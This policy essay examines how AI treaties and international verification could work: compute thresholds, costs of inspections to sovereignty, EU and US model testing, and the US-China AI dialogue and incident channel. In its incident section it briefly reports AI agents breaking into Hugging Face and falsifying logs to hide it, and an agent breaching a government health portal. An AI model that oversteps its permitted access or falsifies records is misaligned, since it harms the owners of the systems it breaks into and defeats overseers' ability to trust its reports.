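Rules against AI misuse can become more intrusive too. While only a few companies have the most capable models, a government can prevent much misuse by regulating those companies, which can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. This gets harder as more developers catch up. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, then within a year a developer could match a model just over that threshold with one the law doesn't cover, unless legislators lowered the threshold.

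Released weights weaken control further, because users can run the models on their own machines. The draft treaty estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, two capable models whose weights anyone can download. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop developers from training similar models but wouldn't remove existing copies.

Running such models also gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price of running open models with a given score on a difficult science test by more than two-thirds each year. The estimate is based on few models and a short period, so the trend may not last.

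The table shows whom a government might have to control as models spread.

| Who can run a dangerous model | Whom the government has to control | What it may have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a few developers | Those developers | Safeguards and account records |
| Anyone who rents enough chips | Cloud companies and their customers | Customers' identities and activities |
| Anyone with some hardware of their own | Laboratories and suppliers | Orders for DNA and equipment, and who uses them |
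| Almost anyone with a laptop | Individuals | Private computers and messages |

In his reply to Chan, Zheng Lefeng describes how efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons made governments responsible for regulating institutions, companies and individuals on their territory. Those efforts could rely on strict control of scarce materials. Zheng argues that AI has spread too widely for governments to rely on quantitative limits or control of materials, so they need other tools.

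O'Hanlon, in the same collection, suggests "societal verification" of leading scientists' activities. In arms control, this usually means that colleagues and other members of the public watch for signs of a violation and report them. It could help catch a scientist making a pathogen, but it could also encourage people to report colleagues whose work they didn't understand.

Screening everyone would be much more intrusive than watching a few laboratories. Suppose 10 million people in a country use AI and ten of them are planning an attack. A screening program that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police would have to investigate more than a thousand innocent people for each plotter the program caught.

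A committee in New York might notice little of this. If a country passed a law that let the police search private computers for forbidden models, the committee could record one more X in its matrix. The foreign check would still consist of reading documents, and the government would give up little control to outsiders. The government might even welcome the law as an excuse to watch its opponents. The law would mainly reduce citizens' privacy, which a measure of sovereignty costs doesn't include.

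Governments don't have to go that far. For biological weapons, they could concentrate on laboratories and DNA suppliers, since even a person with an excellent model needs materials and equipment. Qi wants controls to be proportionate to the risk, and Zheng would give priority to the most catastrophic uses. Cyberattacks are harder to contain this way because an attacker may need only a computer and a network connection.

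Development limits could spare citizens some of this intrusion if they kept anyone from building dangerous models. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors to its data centers should also consider how closely it might otherwise have to watch its own population. But a limit only has this advantage if it takes effect before someone releases a dangerous model's weights.

Enforcing development limits could also intrude on private homes if the threshold were very low. If people could combine ordinary gaming chips for a forbidden run, inspectors might have to monitor consumer hardware, which Scher and Thiergart warn would cause major privacy problems. However, they think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to gather enough chips for such a run.

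### Where the cost jumps

The first foreign inspector is likely to burden a state more than later ones. Before the first visit, the government has to pass a law giving foreigners a right to enter, decide their legal protections, and train people to escort them. It also gives up the principle that only its own officials inspect its facilities. Later visits mostly use the arrangements already in place.

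More visits can still be a serious obstacle, as the American and Soviet disagreement over three or seven inspections a year showed in 1963.

Sovereignty costs also jump when inspectors move from checking equipment to checking code, because code can help a rival build a better model and a chip count seldom does. They jump again when inspectors first enter a military site, even if the inspectors ask the same questions there as at a commercial data center.

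The loss of sovereignty also jumps, less visibly, when other governments can change the threshold. The draft treaty allows changes after it takes effect, and it requires only a few parties to agree so that it can respond quickly. Its executive council would start with only the United States and China. Suppose a third country has one data center with 5,000 chips, well below a threshold based on 29,000 chips. If the council lowers the threshold two years later to a level that 3,200 chips can reach, the country has to admit inspectors because of a decision in which it had no vote.

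The country could protect itself by insisting on a right to reject new thresholds. But if every member had that right, the treaty could not keep up as algorithms improved. A compromise might limit in advance how far and how often the council could lower the threshold, so that each government knew how many of its sites might eventually come under inspection.

### What lowers the cost

Governments that trust each other can accept more doubt about compliance, so they can agree to less intrusive checks. In the earlier example of sampling records, inspectors who settled for an 80 percent chance of finding a breach instead of 95 percent could check about 160 records instead of 300. But trust can be misplaced, and the Soviet biological weapons program shows how much a government can hide while belonging to a treaty with light checks.

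Reciprocity makes inspections easier to accept, since each side learns about the other. Harack and colleagues note that in some agreements, states both prove their own compliance and check that of others. But an equal exchange is difficult when one side has many more sites. If the United States and China each allowed 18 visits a year, as the United States and Russia did under New START, American inspectors could visit China's small number of sites many times, while Chinese inspectors could visit only about half of the 35 American sites in the June data. Countries that host clusters for foreign companies would gain even less from an exchange if they had no rival whose sites they wanted to see.

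Each visit exposes less when inspectors check a narrower question, such as whether a site's cables are too slow for a large training run. Devices that output only yes or no could also reduce what is exposed.

Governments can also make inspections easier by influencing where chips are located. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments offer universities and small companies tax incentives or other support for keeping their chips in large shared data centers. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, although the owners would have less control over their equipment. Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where every inspection would put unrelated secrets at risk.

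Some governments might accept more inspection in return for something they want. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries. If the United States could reliably check how buyers use the chips, it might be able to replace some of those restrictions with monitoring. A government that cannot buy the chips at all might see a data center with foreign monitors as an improvement.

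## How much outside checking have governments and developers accepted so far?

AI developers already let some outsiders test their models, and the United States and China have begun official talks about AI risks. These arrangements are better evidence than any proposed treaty of what companies and governments will tolerate. However, some are only promises, and few involve outsiders the developer has much reason to fear.

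### What developers accept

By 2025, the EU, the United States and China all had laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI developers, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has unusually strong powers of this kind. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

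The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model. The Commission can also order an evaluation to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

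The EU's AI Act gives a foreign authority the legal right to examine an American company's models. The company can avoid this only by keeping its models off the European market. But the Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, which are the ones a rival government would most want to see. The powers were also only a few months old in late 2026, so they are better evidence of what European law allows than of how developers react when an official asks for their code.

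In the United States, testing by the federal government is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. CAISI can make recommendations but can't stop a company from releasing a model.

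One American agency has done deeper checks. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories in a Top Secret setting to test whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. The agency and Anthropic have also developed software to detect dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers. Anthropic probably couldn't have done this alone, because many of the facts needed to judge a model's answers are presumably classified.

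An executive order of June 2026 extends classified testing to computer attacks. It encourages developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The benchmark for identifying these models is also classified, because publishing the threshold might reveal what American agencies can do themselves.

Independent audits would bring in outside checkers who don't work for the federal government. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 also gives outside auditors a role, but it is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company.

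The Illinois audits would happen on a routine schedule rather than at the company's invitation. Embedded evaluators would be more intrusive in where and how often they look. Someone who is there all year can notice what an annual visitor would miss, such as a safety test that staff skipped in a busy week. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to stay, or to publish, may hesitate to report the skipped test.

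### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), a short report by China's state news agency, gives much the same terms. The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence", a name President Trump prefers.

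Trade officials have led the US-China talks on AI. China's commerce ministry said the first round took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led that round together.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society mainly blames its staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran it had neither the technical capacity to deal with frontier models nor authority over them.

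The new talks could come closer to addressing compliance checking. In remarks prepared for 10 November, Bessent said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Each government would learn how the other tests models, but neither would have to let the other test its own models.

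Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi said more loosely that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither version explains how one military would learn whether an officer in the other had really made a decision or had only approved a machine's recommendation.

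China's account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. UDN reported that the two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November.

The table compares the incident channel with two of the domestic or regional checks.

| Dimension | European Commission's powers | American testing before release | US–China incident channel |
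|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | Documents, models, source code | Unreleased models | Whatever the other government reports |
| Where they examine it | Through technical access to the model | In settings that may be classified | In their own capital |
| Who examines it | Commission staff or experts they appoint | The developer's own government | A rival government |
| What triggers the check | Unanswered questions or a suspected risk | The developer's consent | An incident, not yet defined |
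| How often it happens | Case by case | Before a release | After an incident |
| Who keeps the information | The Commission, in confidence | The American government | The rival government |

The incident channel is the only one of the three that gives information directly to a rival, but it is the least intrusive because the sending government decides what to include.

### Has either government accepted foreign access?

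The published terms give neither the American nor the Chinese government the right to enter the other country's data centers or AI companies, test its unreleased models, or demand its records.

Trump seemed to rule out outside checking after the September summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported. But in an interview the same week, he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together.

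American officials have tried to limit who can use some models. An order under export-control rules barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because foreign adversaries or private groups might get past its safeguards. A government with that concern is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine a model's weights.

American companies have been more open to outside checking than their government. Anthropic worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on the small blind test described earlier, and companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe are subject to the Commission's powers. But Britain is an American ally, the Commission regulates a market the companies want to be in, and neither is competing with them to build the most capable model.

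### What the incident channel would need

The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. According to Stan, American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but a government can largely decide for itself which incidents do.

VOA, an American government broadcaster, asked several specialists which incidents might count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested one trigger could be an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan, who had proposed hotlines in his Brookings essay, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divided incidents into deliberate attacks using AI and accidents or unexpected behavior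 during AI research. Reporting the second kind could be far more sensitive, because a report might have to describe an unannounced model.

Recent cases show why a definition matters. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's definition would have required a call to Beijing, while Chan's might have required one only if the breach caused enough harm.

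Triolo thinks both countries first need rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, because a government can't share an incident it hasn't heard about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to do so.

New York's RAISE Act will require such reports, but they will go to the state government. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two federal bills that would add national reporting requirements. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and say whether each one was associated with their internal use of a model. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced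 in June, would require reports when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can speed up or automate AI research.

Those reports could make an incident channel more useful, but they would not make it checkable. If Beijing reported nothing, or a New York summary listed no incidents, that would not prove that nothing had happened. The falsified logs at Hugging Face point to another problem, because a government might pass on a company's report in good faith and still be wrong.

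### Is this as much as the rivalry allows?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. At a panel covered by VOA, he said the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore has secrets to protect, and China has reason to suspect that any limit would keep it behind.

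Events in November fit his view. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them in other countries' data centers. Exporters now need licenses to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The American government acted on its own authority rather than offering to relax its controls in return for monitoring, and China threatened countermeasures.

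Asia Society agrees that mistrust is fundamental but considers the American and Chinese bureaucracies a more immediate obstacle. In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the authority to do it, and the officials in charge don't have the expertise. In April 2026, for example, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. China has no clearly empowered body to evaluate frontier models.

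Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA she thinks AI safety talks have probably become less likely since allegations emerged that Nvidia chips were diverted to China. Part of the reason, she said, is that Chinese officials see infighting in Washington and don't know whom to talk to.

Better agencies should lead to shared definitions and perhaps joint tests if weak institutions are the main obstacle, but they would mostly make the talks better organized if the main obstacle is rivalry. Both obstacles were present in late 2026, so the results to date can't show which matters more. But Trump's refusal to "open it up" was a political choice, and a larger staff at CAISI would not reverse it.

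The two explanations agree on where cooperation is likely to start. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years, beginning with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The talks would reach the loss of human control over AI only in its most optimistic case. It thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject, since neither country wants third parties to gain such weapons. Cyberattacks are more awkward because the United States accuses China of hacking its critical infrastructure. This is a problem for the incident channel because the most obvious incidents to report are break-ins by AI agents.

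### Could domestic audits prepare the way?

A more hopeful argument is that governments can build much of what foreign checks would need before they agree to any. Baker, for example, recommends a modest starting system that would already have the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly if governments became willing to do so. Harack and colleagues likewise expect near-term research and national policy to reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements.

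Domestic audits could make international inspection easier. To satisfy a yearly auditor, a developer needs orderly records of its training runs, staff who can explain them, and an agreed meaning for words such as "incident". An international inspector could use the same records and definitions. Without them, a treaty body might spend its first years arguing about what companies should record.

Some American policy specialists want the government to pay for part of this preparation. Fist and colleagues, led by writers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, include verification technology among seven areas for action. They want faster development of tools that would let parties who distrust each other make agreements. One of their criteria is that a measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks they worry about never appear. They also want to extend the American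 lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A government could therefore fund the research for years without intending to let anyone in to inspect.

American and Chinese scholars have started to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check. For example, inspectors might be able to check a claim that no training run at a certain site exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly.

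Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification that they regard as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Likely examples are an auditor reading a company's records (oversight), a zero-knowledge proof (proof) and a recorder on a data center's cables (infrastructure).

According to the paper, some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and finding practical arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but experts from both countries have agreed on a list of approaches, which could save official negotiators some time.

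### From a domestic auditor to a foreign inspector

A company that accepts an auditor from its own government has not necessarily agreed to accept one from a rival government. If an American official leaks an American developer's code, the United States can prosecute the official, and both the company and the government want to prevent such leaks. A Chinese inspector who learned the same information could take it back to China, where it would be valuable.

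Foreign governments also need a different kind of evidence. An entirely secret American test can reassure the US government, but China would have no reason to trust a result from a test it had never seen, scored against a threshold it didn't know. The classified testing under the June order may therefore make American officials better at evaluating models without giving them much evidence they could show China.

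Domestic audits are least useful as preparation for limits on governments themselves. Auditors can catch a company that breaks national law, but they may be unable or unwilling to expose a secret program run by the government that employs or licenses them. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an online essay about how AI treaties might fail, warns that regulators in China can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce even national law consistently.

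The same essay describes a more encouraging precedent. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work in China with two Chinese nuclear bodies, both part of ministries led by the Communist Party. Although these domestic regulators are not fully independent, they are competent enough for foreign inspectors to work with.

China is one of the five recognized nuclear powers, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require it to accept safeguards. It volunteered certain civilian facilities for inspection and excluded its weapons program. The inspectors also work for an international agency rather than the American government. The Chinese case shows that foreign inspectors can build on domestic regulation once a government has agreed to let them in, but not that good domestic regulation leads a government to agree.

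The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could let both countries practice without either admitting the other's evaluators. American and Chinese evaluators could each download the same openly released model, run the same tests at home and compare their scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the reason without exposing either country's secrets. If one side then asked to repeat the tests on a model that the other had not released, the decision would be harder.
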